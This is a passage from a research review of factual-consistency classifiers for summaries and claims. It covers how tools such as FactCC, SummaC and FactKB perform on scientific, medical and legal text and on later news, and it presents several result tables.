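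The task changed along with the domain. A summariser writes its claims from the document, so a claim usually shares much of the document's wording. The people who wrote SciFact's claims hadn't seen the abstract, and HealthVer's claims come from web pages whose authors may never have read the paper. A true claim may therefore share few words with its evidence. Classifiers that judge claims partly by copied wording, as FactCC seems to, would struggle with such claims whatever their topic.

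HealthVer also uses a different labelling rule. When a claim made several statements, annotators labelled it as supported if the evidence backed one of them and did not address the rest. For example, one claim says that vitamins C and D may help the immune system fight COVID-19. Under this rule, a paper that confirms the benefit of vitamin D and never mentions vitamin C supports the claim, but a consistency classifier should reject the claim. Training on more realistic errors would make a classifier more likely to disagree with HealthVer's label here.

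CovidFact has wrong labels of another kind. One of its "false" claims says that a vaccine triggers "systemic" allergic reactions where the original says "rare" ones, but a reaction can be both. Saakyan and colleagues asked crowd workers to check altered claims and found that 76% of those above the chosen cutoff really contradicted the original. If the same share holds for the finished dataset, about a quarter of its "false" claims are still true, and a perfect classifier would score only 88%, the average of 100% on the true claims and 76% on the "false" ones. That is still far above the 50% to 59% that the news-trained classifiers in the table achieved.

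### Artificial errors from the same field

CovidFact's false claims are artificial, so the dataset can also serve as training data. Saakyan and colleagues trained the large version of RoBERTa on each of four datasets and measured each resulting model's plain accuracy on CovidFact, with the evidence sentences supplied.

| Training data | Accuracy on CovidFact |
|---|---|
| FEVER (Wikipedia claims) | 48.3% |
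| SciFact | 56.9% |
| MNLI | 61.3% |
| CovidFact | 83.5% |
| None; always answer "false" | 67.8% |

Three of the four versions did worse than a program that labels every claim false. Adding FEVER's examples to CovidFact's lowered accuracy from 83.5% to 74.8%, so extra training data from another source can make a classifier less accurate.

The high score from training on CovidFact's own data is unsurprising, since the same program made the false claims for training and testing. But the model also did well on SciFact, where a person wrote the false claims, scoring 80.8% compared with 83.7% for a model trained on SciFact itself. The test had 188 claims, so the difference is about five or six claims. Always answering "supported" would score 66%.

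This is some of the best evidence that artificial errors can be useful outside news if they come from the right field. A claim-only version of the model did no better on CovidFact than the program that always answers "false", so the edits don't seem to be detectable from the claim alone. However, Saakyan and colleagues used a model trained on SciFact to choose which words to replace, so their edits may resemble SciFact's false claims more than they otherwise would. SciFact's false claims were also written deliberately, so the test doesn't show that the model can detect natural errors.

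The transfer was also one-sided, since a model trained on SciFact scored only 56.9% on CovidFact. Saakyan and colleagues attribute this to CovidFact's mix of technical and everyday claims, which SciFact lacks. SciFact is also much smaller, with about 500 supported or contradicted training claims to CovidFact's 3,263.

Sarrouti and colleagues likewise found that models did much better on HealthVer when trained on real medical claims than when trained on claims written for a dataset or taken from other fields. Such comparisons can't isolate the effect of the field, because medical training data usually also resembles the test data in the style of its claims and the habits of its annotators.

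### Summaries that doctors and lawyers checked

*Evaluating the Factuality of Zero-shot Summarizers Across Varied Domains* (Ramprasad, Krishna and colleagues, 2024) provides data for testing how well classifiers judge summaries in specialised fields, which fact-checking datasets don't measure. The researchers had two language models, GPT-3.5 and Flan-T5-XL, summarise 50 news articles, 50 US legislative bills and 50 medical papers from PubMed. They hired two linguists to check the news summaries, two lawyers for the bills and two doctors for the medical papers. These experts marked every sentence that the source didn't support. Checking 100 summaries in each field cost about $3,000 in total, which helps explain why such data is scarce.

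Ramprasad and colleagues then compared the experts' judgments with the scores of four automatic tools. QAFactEval and QuestEval, like FEQA, compare answers to questions. The other two are versions of SummaC. The first uses an NLI model as it is, while the second adds a small layer that Laban and colleagues trained on FactCC's artificial errors. The table gives rank correlations, where 1 means the tool ranks the summaries in the same order as the experts and 0 means no relation. The last row gives the correlation for the share of three-word sequences in the summary that also occur in the source.

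| Measure | News | Bills | Medical papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| QAFactEval | 0.58 | 0.27 | 0.09 |
| QuestEval | 0.45 | 0.15 | −0.03 |
| SummaC, NLI model only | 0.47 | 0.23 | 0.11 |
| SummaC, with trained layer | 0.59 | 0.30 | 0.06 |
| Share of copied sequences | 0.61 | 0.38 | 0.16 |

Agreement fell by about half or more from news to bills, and almost to zero for medical papers. It fell for both versions of SummaC, including the one that used no artificial errors. These were real summaries, so the change of task in Feng and colleagues' test can't fully explain the poor results outside news.

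In all three fields, counting copied phrases predicted factuality slightly better than any of the tools did. Durmus and colleagues similarly found that the amount of copying predicted human judgments better than FactCC did. A tool that looks reliable on news may owe much of its score to copied wording, which is a weaker guide to factuality in the other two fields.

The result for medical papers is the least certain. The experts found few errors there, so most summaries were equally good and no tool could have closely matched the experts' ranking. With 100 summaries, each correlation also has a margin of error of about 0.2. The drop from news to bills is harder to dismiss, although inconsistent labels lower any tool's correlation, and the lawyers agreed with each other less often (72%) than the linguists (80%) or the doctors (85%).

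The news summaries had the most errors and contained more invented facts. Errors in the summaries of bills and medical papers were more often misreadings of the source, which should have favoured tools built to catch such intrinsic errors. Ramprasad and colleagues suggest that the models had learned more about the news and so added more of that knowledge to their summaries, and that they copied more when summarising medical papers.

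GPT-3.5 and Flan-T5 are now old models, and newer ones may make different errors. The study also selected only articles short enough to fit within the models' input limits. Only about 200 medical papers in the test collection qualified, compared with 22,000 news articles, so the study did not test summaries of full-length papers.

### Genuine errors in peer reviews

*HalluPeer*, which trained detectors on errors planted in reviews of machine-learning papers, also tested four existing verification tools, including an NLI model and a tool for checking answers against retrieved documents. About half of the reviews contained planted errors, so guessing would give about 50% accuracy. The tools scored 51% or 52%. The researchers had set the tools' thresholds using other peer reviews, so poorly chosen thresholds are unlikely to be the main reason for the low accuracy.

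The best of the four reached 64% on single sentences. A whole review is harder to check because any of its sentences can cause a false alarm. The reviews in this test averaged 27 sentences. If a tool wrongly rejects 5% of correct sentences, and rejects a review when any sentence fails, it will reject 1 − 0.95²⁷ = 75% of error-free reviews of that length.

Qwen3-32B, a language model trained on planted errors in reviews, reached 90%. It did about as well on errors planted by a different language model, so it wasn't relying only on patterns specific to one model's errors. But all of the planted errors came from the same list of types.

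The test on the 20 real errors that two experts had found among 1,161 reviews is more informative. The trained Qwen3-32B performed best on this test. The detailed counts confirm that its 22.1% false-alarm rate is per review, so only 7.4% of its flags were correct.

| Model | Flawed reviews found (of 20) | False alarms | Share of flags that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, untrained | 14 | 388 | 3.5% |
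| Qwen2.5-7B, trained on planted errors | 16 | 264 | 5.7% |
| Qwen3-32B, untrained | 19 | 337 | 5.3% |
| Qwen3-32B, trained on planted errors | 20 | 252 | 7.4% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, untrained | 20 | 376 | 5.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, untrained | 17 | 3 | 85% |

"Untrained" means that the model received instructions but no training on peer reviews. Untrained Qwen3-32B already found 19 of the 20 genuine errors. Training on artificial errors raised this to all 20 and removed 85 false alarms, a quarter of the total.

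Claude Opus 4.7 found 17 of the 20 genuine errors and raised three false alarms, while the trained Qwen3-32B found all 20 and raised 252 false alarms. Claude's balanced accuracy was slightly higher, at 92% compared with 89%, and a person checking its flags would have to read 20 reviews instead of 272. The difference in false alarms is too large to be due to chance, but the difference in errors found could be, because there were so few genuine errors.

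Some of the apparent false alarms might be errors that the experts missed, which would make the trained model look worse than it is. A separate check suggests that this isn't the main explanation. The researchers examined 200 passages that their detector had flagged in a larger set of reviews and confirmed 11 errors (5.5%). Some of the false alarms arose because a reviewer had accurately repeated an exaggerated claim from the paper under review.

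The four existing tools were not tested on genuine errors. They scored near chance on planted errors, some of which may be harder to find than genuine ones. The untrained Qwen3-32B found 61% of the reviews with planted errors and 95% of those with genuine errors. The 20 errors that the experts noticed may have been the more obvious ones.

### Terminology, numbers, hedging and length

Technical vocabulary is the difficulty most clearly tied to the field. In an example from Wadden and colleagues, a claim mentions cardiac injury and the abstract reports raised levels of troponin. Connecting the two requires the knowledge that troponin is a protein in heart muscle and that high levels of it indicate damage. In an example from Saakyan and colleagues, a model failed to recognise that a drug correcting immune abnormalities also restrains "immune dysregulation". News articles usually explain such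 terms, but scientific abstracts are written for readers who already know them.

The gap is widest when the claim comes from the public and the evidence comes from scientists. *Check-COVID* (Wang, Harwood and colleagues, 2023) pairs 1,504 claims about the coronavirus, written in everyday language, with passages from journal articles. A system built for fact-checking reached an F1 of 77, while GPT-3.5 reached 70. Wang and colleagues attribute the difference partly to training data from the same field.

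Numbers and comparisons are difficult in news too, but in scientific text they often state the main finding. Replacing "higher" with "lower" in the troponin abstract would turn support into contradiction while barely changing the text. Interpreting some results also requires statistical knowledge. One abstract in HealthVer reports a correlation of 0.041 between vitamin D levels and recovery from COVID-19. To see that this counts against the claim that vitamin D lowers the risk, a reader must know that a correlation so close to zero means practically no relation. A classifier doesn't learn this from FactCC's number swaps, which only train it to check that a figure in the claim matches one in the article.

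Reviewers of machine-learning papers made similar mistakes. One wrote that a method minimises a value, but in the paper the method maximises it. Another referred to the language model Phi-3, but the paper used Phi-2.

Scientists also hedge their findings, and annotators treat hedges inconsistently. One claim in CovidFact is that closed environments facilitate the spread of the coronavirus. The dataset counts it as supported, although the evidence describes this only as "plausible". A strict reader would say the claim turns a possibility into a fact, a kind of error that newer studies of language models have often found. A classifier trained to catch such overstatements would be marked wrong on this example. In HealthVer, some of the claims themselves are hedged, such as one that social distancing "could be effective", which even weak evidence may support.

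FactCC failed on SciFact and the reorganised HealthVer even though both use abstracts, which are much shorter than a typical news article, so length matters less in these tests than one might expect. Wadden and colleagues chose abstracts partly because annotators in earlier studies had often disagreed on full documents. As a result, the datasets can't be used to test how classifiers cope with complete papers. Tests on peer reviews come closer, because the evidence for one sentence may be in a table or an appendix of the paper. *HalluPeer* used a keyword search to select passages from the paper for the four existing tools, so a tool may have failed because the search missed the relevant passage.

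Newer classifiers still have trouble with biomedical claims. Vinod (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Web-Conditioned Scientific Fact-Checking*, tested several systems on 300 claims from BioNLI, a dataset of biomedical abstracts with machine-generated false claims. A version of MiniCheck with 7 billion parameters had a balanced accuracy of 61%, GPT-5 Mini 63% and OpenAI's o1 66%. Vinod raised MiniCheck's score to 69% by splitting each claim into simple facts, matching each fact to a passage and searching trusted websites when MiniCheck was unsure. Without the web search, F1 fell from 66.7 to 62.0, so the search accounts for much of the gain. But a search can only establish whether a claim is true, and the abstract may not support a true claim.

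*VerifAI* (Košprdić, Ljajić and colleagues, 2026) trained a small, specialised NLI model to check answers to biomedical questions and found that it outperformed GPT-4, a much larger general model, on HealthVer. GPT-4 dates from 2023, though, and Claude Opus 4.7 raised few false alarms on peer reviews, which suggests that the comparison could turn out differently with a current model.

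## Tests on later documents and newer text generators

Even if a classifier checks only news, its inputs change over time because the articles report new events and developers keep replacing the systems that summarise them. Either change can occur without the other, as when a system from 2020 summarises an article published today.

A classifier could do worse on newer documents because they contain new names and changed facts. FactCC's base model, BERT, dates from 2018, so its training data doesn't include the name of a company founded in 2022. This may not matter, since the classifier only has to compare the claim with the document. Changed facts could be a bigger problem. If the model memorised that someone is vice president and a newer article calls that person president, a claim with the old title matches what the model memorised but contradicts the article.

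Newer generators could lower a classifier's accuracy even when the documents contain no new names or facts. As generators improve, they stop making obvious mistakes, and the remaining errors are harder to spot. Newer generators change the form of the errors and the style of the correct claims, which is a different dataset shift from the change in documents that later articles bring.

Feng and colleagues argue that classifiers trained on artificial errors perform poorly when the text changes over time or comes from a new domain, but their tests vary only the domain.

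### News articles from before and after 2019

In *Can LMs Generalize to Future Data?*, Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2023) tested later documents directly. Their dataset, TempoSum, has earlier articles (BBC from 2010 to 2017, CNN from 2012 to 2015) and later ones from 2020 to 2022. They used Wikidata, a public database of facts, to find political offices that changed hands after 2019, and selected articles that mention those offices and the politicians involved.

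A 2021 CNN article describes President Joe Biden's plan to speed up vaccination. PEGASUS, a summarisation model trained on no text from after 2019, generated a summary stating that "Vice President Joe Biden" had signed executive orders. It had used the same title correctly for a 2015 article, but in that case it was impossible to tell whether the title came from the article or from the training data.

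Outdated facts like this appeared in 39.8% of PEGASUS's summaries of the later BBC articles, but only 3.9% for CNN. A model trained only on XSum, without pretraining, still produced them in 33.3% of its BBC summaries, so pretraining was not the only source. XSum's articles often pair "Prime Minister" with "David Cameron", and PEGASUS wrongly said that Cameron had defended Britain's response to the coronavirus in 2020.

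Cheang and colleagues annotated summaries of 150 articles from each period and outlet, and compared their judgments with the scores of FactCC and QAFactEval. The table gives the rank correlations between the scores and the human judgments. Fabbri, Wu and colleagues (2021) found in *QAFactEval* that question-based tools such as theirs depend heavily on the methods used to write the questions and to check whether the document answers them.

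| Tool and outlet | Earlier articles | Later articles |
|---|---|---|
| FactCC, BBC | −0.03 | 0.138 |
| FactCC, CNN | 0.219 | 0.235 |
| QAFactEval, BBC | 0.406 | 0.317 |
| QAFactEval, CNN | 0.303 | 0.377 |

FactCC was weak on both earlier and later news and did not decline. QAFactEval did worse on later BBC articles and better on later CNN articles. Both tools' scores agreed only weakly with human judgments on later news, as Cheang and colleagues warn, but the agreement was about as weak on earlier news.

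The samples are also small. The published percentages are consistent with groups of 103 to 127 articles rather than 150, probably because the team dropped articles on which its two annotators disagreed. With 110 articles, a correlation has a margin of error of about 0.19, or perhaps half that if it combines the summaries from all four systems. Three of the four changes in the table are smaller than even the smaller margin.

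A clear drop would have been hard to interpret anyway, because the errors changed along with the dates. The same four systems summarised both groups of articles, but they made a new kind of error on the later ones because what they had learned in training was out of date. On the BBC articles, FactCC's correlation was about zero to begin with, so it had little room to get worse.

### How well language models predict later text

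*Mind the Gap* (2021), a study of language models in general, reports that they become increasingly outdated, and that testing a model on text from the same period as its training data overestimates how well it will handle future text.

Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Is Your LLM Outdated?*, measured how well models predict new text. Their measure, bits per character, is the negative logarithm of the probability a model assigns to a text, divided by the number of characters. A higher value means the model predicted the text less well. The values rose for newer BBC articles but stayed flat for newer Wikipedia pages. GPT-4o classed 92% of a sample of the BBC texts as recent in content and 98% of a sample of the Wikipedia texts as historical. A page created in 2017 may well be about the history of India, so a recent text does not necessarily have unfamiliar content.

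Scientific papers even became easier to predict around March 2024. Zhu and colleagues suspect that people had begun to write more like language models.

This evidence is only indirect for consistency checking. A model may predict an article's text poorly and still identify which claims the article supports, and neither study tested whether this happens.

### Documents that contradict a model's memory

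Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) came closer to the Biden problem in *Judging Against the Reference*. They asked language models to grade an answer against a reference answer, which is like checking a claim against a very short document. They replaced the reference with a different name or term and told the models to grade against the new one. In one case the new reference was the racing driver Lando Norris, and the model marked the answer "Lando Norris" as incorrect.

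For each question, the team paired both the original reference and its replacement with a matching answer and a wrong one, so guessing gives 50% accuracy. The team took some replacements at random from other questions and had GPT-5 write others as plausible alternatives. The table gives accuracy in percent on SciQ, a set of science questions, and FreshQA, which includes questions whose answers change over time.

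| Model | SciQ, original | SciQ, random replacement | FreshQA, original | FreshQA, plausible replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 98.5 | 49.8 | 98.0 | 89.6 |
| Qwen3-30B | 98.6 | 49.3 | 98.9 | 97.2 |
| Qwen3-30B, reasoning first | 99.0 | 85.2 | 98.8 | 98.9 |
| GPT-5 | 97.6 | 95.3 | 100.0 | 99.7 |

Memory does seem to be the cause, because the models could follow an incorrect reference when it matched their own answer. Lee and colleagues took questions that a model had got wrong and used its answers as the new references, and accuracy returned almost to its original level.

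The random replacements exaggerate how news changes over time. A replacement can be a person with no connection to the question, whereas a new president is usually someone who could plausibly hold the office. The last column is therefore the better guide, and its losses are small except for GPT-4o.

Lee and colleagues conclude that more capable models do not solve the problem. Their GPT-5 results are evidence against this, since the model lost no more than 2.8 points on any of the four question sets. *Task Matters* (2025) also found that GPT-4o relied on its own knowledge as a judge, and warns that stronger models may do so more. But it bases this warning on how GPT-5.2 handled conflicting information in other tasks, and did not check GPT-5.2's verdicts as a judge.

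Contradictory facts also seem to affect newer generators less than they affected PEGASUS. *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input* (2026) had nine open-weight models write text from true and from deliberately false data in four languages. The texts based on false data were less faithful by only about 1% of the rating scale. The language models that rated the texts were biased in favor of true data, and this bias was several times larger than that difference. One of them gave scores within one point of the human scores 81% of the time, so its overall agreement with people did not reveal the bias.

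### Citation checks on papers from after the training cutoff

The strongest effect of date comes from a related task, recognising invented or incorrect references to scientific papers. *HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) tested language models on this task. Most of its genuine references are to papers from 2021 to 2023. A separate set has 300 genuine references from 2024 and 2025, along with 148 false ones.

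GPT-5.1 wrongly flagged 41.1% of the genuine references in the main set and 75.9% of the later ones. Eight of the twelve models, including GPT-5.1, flagged between 59.5% and 88.7% of the later references, evidently because they treated unfamiliar papers as fakes. In the same round of tests, the rates for two models with more recent training data hardly changed. Claude Sonnet 4.6 went from 12.7% to 12.0%, and Claude Opus 4.7 from 7.2% to 7.3%.

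Kim and colleagues caution that these two models may have seen the later papers in training. The false-alarm rates are also unstable. Rewording the prompt changed a model's rate by 10 to 37 points. When the team repeated the main test four months later, the rate for Opus had risen to 15.4%, a far larger change than the difference between earlier and later papers.

*HALLMARK* gave the models only a citation's title, authors, venue and year, so they had to rely on memory to check it. The results show how much worse a checker that relies on memory can do on newer material. A consistency classifier receives the evidence along with the claim, so its performance should decline less, to the extent that it uses the document.

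Evidence helps only if the model uses it well. Even with access to three paper databases, GPT-5.1 flagged 47.8% of the genuine references in the main set as fabricated, because it tended to treat a reference's absence from any one database as proof that it was made up. Giving models their cutoff date reduced false alarms on recent papers, but mostly because they then declined to answer.

### Older and newer summarisation systems

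AggreFact provides the main evidence on how changes in the generator affect accuracy. Tang, Goyal and colleagues built it for *Understanding Factual Errors in Summarization* (2022) from nine human-labelled datasets of CNN/DailyMail and XSum summaries, and grouped the summaries by the system that wrote them. The oldest group mostly predates the Transformer, the network design behind today's language models. The middle group has early Transformer systems such as GPT-2, and the newest has BART, PEGASUS and T5. The table gives balanced accuracy in percent for five of the nine tools they tested.

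| Tool | CNN/DailyMail: oldest | Middle | Newest | XSum: oldest | Middle | Newest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| QAFactEval | 80.3 | 69.1 | 61.6 | 60.5 | 59.6 | 65.9 |
| SummaC-Conv (with trained layer) | 78.9 | 69.8 | 70.3 | 67.5 | 64.6 | 67.0 |
| SummaC-ZS (NLI model only) | 76.3 | 76.5 | 63.3 | 53.3 | 51.4 | 56.1 |
| QuestEval | 65.2 | 64.3 | 63.7 | 59.7 | 60.1 | 61.6 |
| ChatGPT, asked for a verdict | 74.3 | 64.5 | 66.2 | 60.1 | 69.2 | 62.6 |

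On CNN/DailyMail, all nine tools scored lower on the newest group of summaries than on the oldest, by 13 points on average. Tang and colleagues attribute the gap to obvious errors in the oldest systems' output, such as repetition. On XSum, however, six of the eight tools with scores for every group did slightly better on the newest summaries.

The contrast probably arose because all the XSum systems learned from the same flawed BBC summaries, so a better design did not stop them from inventing facts. About 70% of XSum errors were extrinsic in every group. In CNN/DailyMail summaries, the share was about half and fell slightly. The broad mix of errors therefore changed little in either dataset, which suggests that CNN/DailyMail errors of each type became harder to detect.

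These shares are rough, however. Two teams labelled the same XSum summaries and arrived at very different mixes of error types.

Different annotators may also account for some of the CNN/DailyMail drop. Kryściński and colleagues labeled summaries from only the oldest systems, while another dataset, CLIFF, covers only the newest. CLIFF's annotators reached a kappa of just 0.45 on CNN/DailyMail summaries, and unreliable labels lower any tool's score.

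AggreFact doesn't test whether training on artificial errors makes a classifier lose accuracy faster on newer text, because FactCC was not among its nine tools and artificial errors like those used to train FactCC played little part in training them. The partial exception is SummaC-Conv, which learned a layer from FactCC's data, but *SummaC* (2021) reports that this layer has only 50 parameters. Tools of very different designs all did worse on newer CNN/DailyMail summaries, so artificial training errors can't be the general explanation. The best evidence on FactCC itself is Pagnoni and colleagues' finding that it too did better on older CNN/DailyMail systems.

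### Why one threshold does not fit both datasets

Tang and colleagues chose a separate threshold for each tool, dataset and group of systems, using summaries that they kept out of the test. For every tool that needed a threshold, the best threshold was higher on average for CNN/DailyMail than for XSum in all three groups. XSum summaries reword the article so freely that even correct ones score low, whereas CNN/DailyMail summaries stay close to the article, so a small departure may indicate an error.

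Suppose a tool scores correct summaries 0.9 and wrong ones 0.6 on CNN/DailyMail, but 0.5 and 0.2 on XSum. It ranks the summaries within each dataset perfectly, so a threshold of 0.75 on CNN/DailyMail and 0.35 on XSum separates all the correct summaries from the wrong ones. A shared threshold of 0.55 accepts every CNN/DailyMail summary and rejects every XSum summary, which gives a balanced accuracy of 50% on both.

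A developer who switches to a generator that rewords more freely could have the same problem. The old threshold would reject too many correct summaries, and the classifier would seem outdated even though only its threshold needed adjusting.

Thresholds don't explain the drop on CNN/DailyMail. Tang and colleagues had adjusted them for each group, and two of the ChatGPT tools, which give a verdict without a threshold, also lost 8 and 17 points. The size of the drop is less certain because it depends on how the thresholds are set. With a single threshold for all the newest CNN/DailyMail summaries, QAFactEval scored 67.8% instead of 61.6%, and SummaC-Conv scored 61.0% instead of 70.3%. Both tools still scored well below their results on the oldest group, but QAFactEval now scored higher than SummaC-Conv.

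### Summaries by language models

Tang and colleagues called for "living" benchmarks that keep adding summaries by newer systems. LLM-AggreFact later did this across many domains. *FaithBench* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2024) concentrates on hard cases. Ten language models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, wrote its summaries of 66 short passages, and 11 annotators labeled the summaries.

GPT-4 Turbo had the highest balanced accuracy of the twelve detectors, at 57.7%. TrueTeacher scored 54.2%, and three versions of MiniCheck scored between 50.5% and 55.0%.

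These scores are weak evidence of accuracy on typical summaries by language models, because Bao and colleagues chose passages on whose summaries five detectors had disagreed. If five detectors split three to two on a summary, either three or two of them are right, so their average accuracy on such summaries must be between 40% and 60%, however good they are elsewhere. MiniCheck was not one of the five, so this limit doesn't apply to it directly, but many of the same summaries are probably difficult for it too.

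FaithBench also defines errors more loosely. It labels an addition "benign" if common knowledge supports it but the passage doesn't, and counts such additions as acceptable when scoring detectors. A strict consistency classifier would reject a benign addition and be marked wrong. A benign addition was the worst problem in 21% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's summaries.

In *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*, Tamber, Bao and colleagues (2025) ran the same detectors on summaries from several generations of systems. They left out FaithBench's benign and questionable cases. The table gives balanced accuracy, in percent, when the detector judges the whole summary at once.

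| Detector | AggreFact, newest group | RAGTruth summaries | FaithBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| TrueTeacher | 77.6 | 61.6 | 53.3 |
| MiniCheck, 355 million parameters | 74.2 | 66.3 | 55.0 |
| MiniCheck, 7 billion parameters | 79.9 | 79.4 | 55.7 |
| GPT-4o | 81.6 | 82.6 | 65.9 |
| o3-mini | 82.1 | 79.8 | 68.8 |

RAGTruth's summaries come from GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral, language models of 2022 and 2023. The larger MiniCheck and GPT-4o classified them about as accurately as summaries by BART and its contemporaries, so classifiers are not necessarily less accurate on text from newer generators. TrueTeacher's score fell by 16 points. It was trained on natural errors, but they came from T5, one of the systems in AggreFact's newest group, so it may have learned to detect errors typical of that generation of systems. A poorly set threshold or the change of documents could also explain the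 drop.

Tamber and colleagues got much better results on FaithBench, with a balanced accuracy of 84.0%, by showing the detector, o3-mini, the other nine summaries of the same passage with human annotators' marks. It still accepted 50 of the 84 summaries with benign additions, which a strict checker should reject. The method also needs people to label several summaries of every passage in advance, so it is better suited to comparing generators on a fixed set of passages than to checking new documents.

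A detector's mistakes can distort such comparisons. The company Vectara ranks more than 130 language models by how often its own detector, HHEM, flags their summaries. For the ten models in FaithBench, this ranking reversed the human labels' order for 16 of the 45 pairs, whereas o3-mini with annotated examples reversed six. Some of the difference may come from the passages, since FaithBench uses only difficult ones.

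All the generators in these human-labelled tests date from 2024 or earlier. Leaderboards add newer models quickly, but they score them with a detector, so they can't be used to check whether that detector still works.

### A new generator on the same documents

RAGTruth also allows a cleaner test of changing only the generator, because six language models responded to the same prompts and documents. *Grounding Probes* (Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski, 2026) trained a detector on 15,090 human-labelled responses from RAGTruth. A separate language model processes the document, the question and the response, and a simple classifier uses that model's internal activity to predict whether the response contains an error.

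When the training data included text from all six generators, ROC-AUC was between 88% and 89% with each of four reading models. Leaving a generator out of training and then testing on it lowered ROC-AUC by about two points. The drop was similarly small when the test prompts were also new.

Training on artificial errors can also carry over between generators. In *HalluPeer*, F1 on one task changed by 0.01 to 0.02 on average when other language models planted the errors. But the six generators in RAGTruth belong to roughly the same generation, and Min and colleagues' maths detector lost 23 points on one new generator and far less on others. These results don't establish that detectors transfer to a newer generation of models with similarly little loss.

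A detector that ranks responses well may also be of limited use when a better generator makes fewer errors. Rathmayr and colleagues' detector, at its default threshold, had an F1 of 0.40 on the two RAGTruth generators that made errors in about 10% of their responses, compared with 0.76 on all six generators together.

### An experiment that varies only the date

A test of whether later documents hurt a classifier's performance would have to change only the documents' dates and keep the generator and types of error fixed. TempoSum kept the generators fixed, but the errors changed. AggreFact changed the generators, and *HALLMARK* supplied no documents.

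The experiment could use articles from one outlet on similar topics, half from before the classifier's training cutoff and half from after it. One generator would summarise them all. Its training data should extend past the later articles, so that outdated knowledge does not cause extra errors in that half. People would then label each error by type, because a language model used as a judge might itself be biased towards familiar facts. The researchers would compare the classifier's recall on the same error types in both halves, along with its false alarms on correct claims.

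The later articles might simply be harder to check. A second classifier with the same design and the same artificial training errors, but a base model pretrained on text from both periods, would control for this. If the older classifier lost eight points on the later articles and the newer one lost three, outdated pretraining would account for five of the eight points. Testing both classifiers on FactCC-style errors and on natural errors would also show whether training on artificial errors makes the loss worse.

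The test would need more labels than TempoSum has. If balanced accuracy is around 75%, measuring the change in one classifier's score between the two periods to within five points takes about 290 correct and 290 incorrect claims from each period, or nearly 1,200 in total. Kryściński and colleagues' crowd workers needed 225 seconds per label, and at that rate labelling each claim three times would take roughly 220 hours.

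## Broader pretraining and wider training data as remedies

Human labels for news summaries barely improved FactCC's scores on scientific claims, so better news labels alone are not a remedy. Developers have also tried extra pretraining on facts, labelled data pooled from many tasks, and training on text from the domain where the classifier will be used. Adapting a classifier to biomedical papers may make it better at checking them, but a good score on those papers then doesn't show how it would handle a domain it hasn't seen. Any of these remedies can also reduce accuracy on text that the classifier used to judge well.

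### Pretraining on a knowledge base

Feng and colleagues designed their classifier, FactKB, to catch errors in names and the relations between them. They expected training on facts about people, places and institutions to help it detect more often when a summary connects the wrong ones. The facts came from YAGO, a knowledge base that stores each fact as a subject, a relation and an object, such as "University of Edinburgh, located in, Scotland".

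A program writes the facts as text and masks some of the names or relations, and RoBERTa learns to fill in the blanks, as it did in its original training on general text. The program writes the facts in three forms, shown here with the Edinburgh fact. Sizes are in tokens, which are words or parts of words.

| Form | Example | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Facts about one entity | University of Edinburgh located in (blank). University of Edinburgh founded by Edinburgh town council. | 5.4 million |
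| Fact with a Wikipedia paragraph | University of Edinburgh located in (blank). The University of Edinburgh is a public research university in Edinburgh, Scotland. | 12.2 million |
| Chain of five facts | University of Edinburgh located in (blank) part of United Kingdom has capital London twinned with Berlin capital of Germany. | 2.7 million |

The program builds the one-entity form by collecting the facts that link the university directly to other entities. It builds the paragraph form by picking a fact at random, hiding its object and adding the opening paragraph of the subject's Wikipedia article. It builds the chain by starting at a random entity and following five random links in a row, so the object of each fact is the subject of the next.

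Only the paragraph form resembles consistency checking, because the model can often find the answer in the accompanying text. In the other two forms, it has to recall the fact or infer it from neighbouring facts.

Feng and colleagues pretrained a separate copy of RoBERTa on each form, making five passes through the text in about an hour and a half. They then fine-tuned each copy on human-labelled news summaries to classify whether a summary is consistent with its article. FactKB's training therefore involves no planted errors.

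### Larger gains on news than on science

The table gives balanced accuracy in percent. The RoBERTa model in the first column of numbers was trained on the same labelled news summaries but had no pretraining on facts.

| Test | RoBERTa alone | One entity | With paragraph | Chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CovidFact | 59.0 | 64.8 | 63.9 | 63.7 |
| HealthVer | 55.0 | 60.1 | 59.0 | 58.5 |
| SciFact | 58.1 | 62.9 | 61.4 | 63.1 |
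| CNN/DailyMail | 62.5 | 77.3 | 77.7 | 78.3 |
| XSum | 62.1 | 77.3 | 76.8 | 76.4 |

The scientific claims were a fair test of an unseen domain, since Feng and colleagues fine-tuned the classifier and chose its settings using only news. The one-entity version gained about five points on each scientific dataset. The test sets are small, but all three versions improved on all three datasets, so the gain is probably real. Feng and colleagues' significance test compares repeated training runs, so it shows that the gain wasn't luck in training, but not that it would hold for other claims.

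The result is still weak. If 14% of claims are wrong and a classifier catches 65% of them but also flags 35% of the correct ones, only 23% of the claims it flags will be wrong.

FactKB's gain over RoBERTa alone was larger on news than on science, so the gap between the two domains grew. RoBERTa averaged 62% on the two kinds of news and 57% on science, while the one-entity version of FactKB averaged 77% and 63%. Pretraining on facts made the classifier better overall, but it did not make news training transfer better.

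Feng and colleagues give an example of the kind of error FactKB catches. An article reports that a girl died after an elephant at Rabat Zoo threw a stone that hit her. The summary says that an elephant was hit by a stone at a zoo in western France. On a scale where 1 means consistent, FactCC gave this summary 1.0 and FactKB gave it 0.004.

YAGO might suit news better than science because it is a general encyclopedic store. Feng and colleagues also pretrained models on five other knowledge bases, including UMLS, a collection of medical terms and relations, but compared these models only on news. On all the news summaries together, RoBERTa scored 88.4% with chains of facts from UMLS and 89.1% with YAGO. If medical facts help with news almost as much as general ones, practice at relating names may matter more than the facts themselves. Some of the facts may not even be true, as one of the paper's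 sample texts gives the astronomer Johannes Kepler's birthplace as Italy instead of Germany. Testing the UMLS version on the three scientific datasets would have shown whether medical facts help with medical claims.

Results on news were best after pretraining on 10,000 to 100,000 generated texts for one to ten passes, and got worse beyond that. Feng and colleagues suspect that the model starts to forget what it learned earlier. A version that combined all three forms scored 74.2% on XSum, lower than each version that used only one.

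The paper is partly motivated by changes in names and relations over time, but Feng and colleagues did not test how performance varies by date. Pretraining on facts could even make a classifier worse on later news, because the model may memorise more facts that have since changed.

### Pooling labelled data from many tasks

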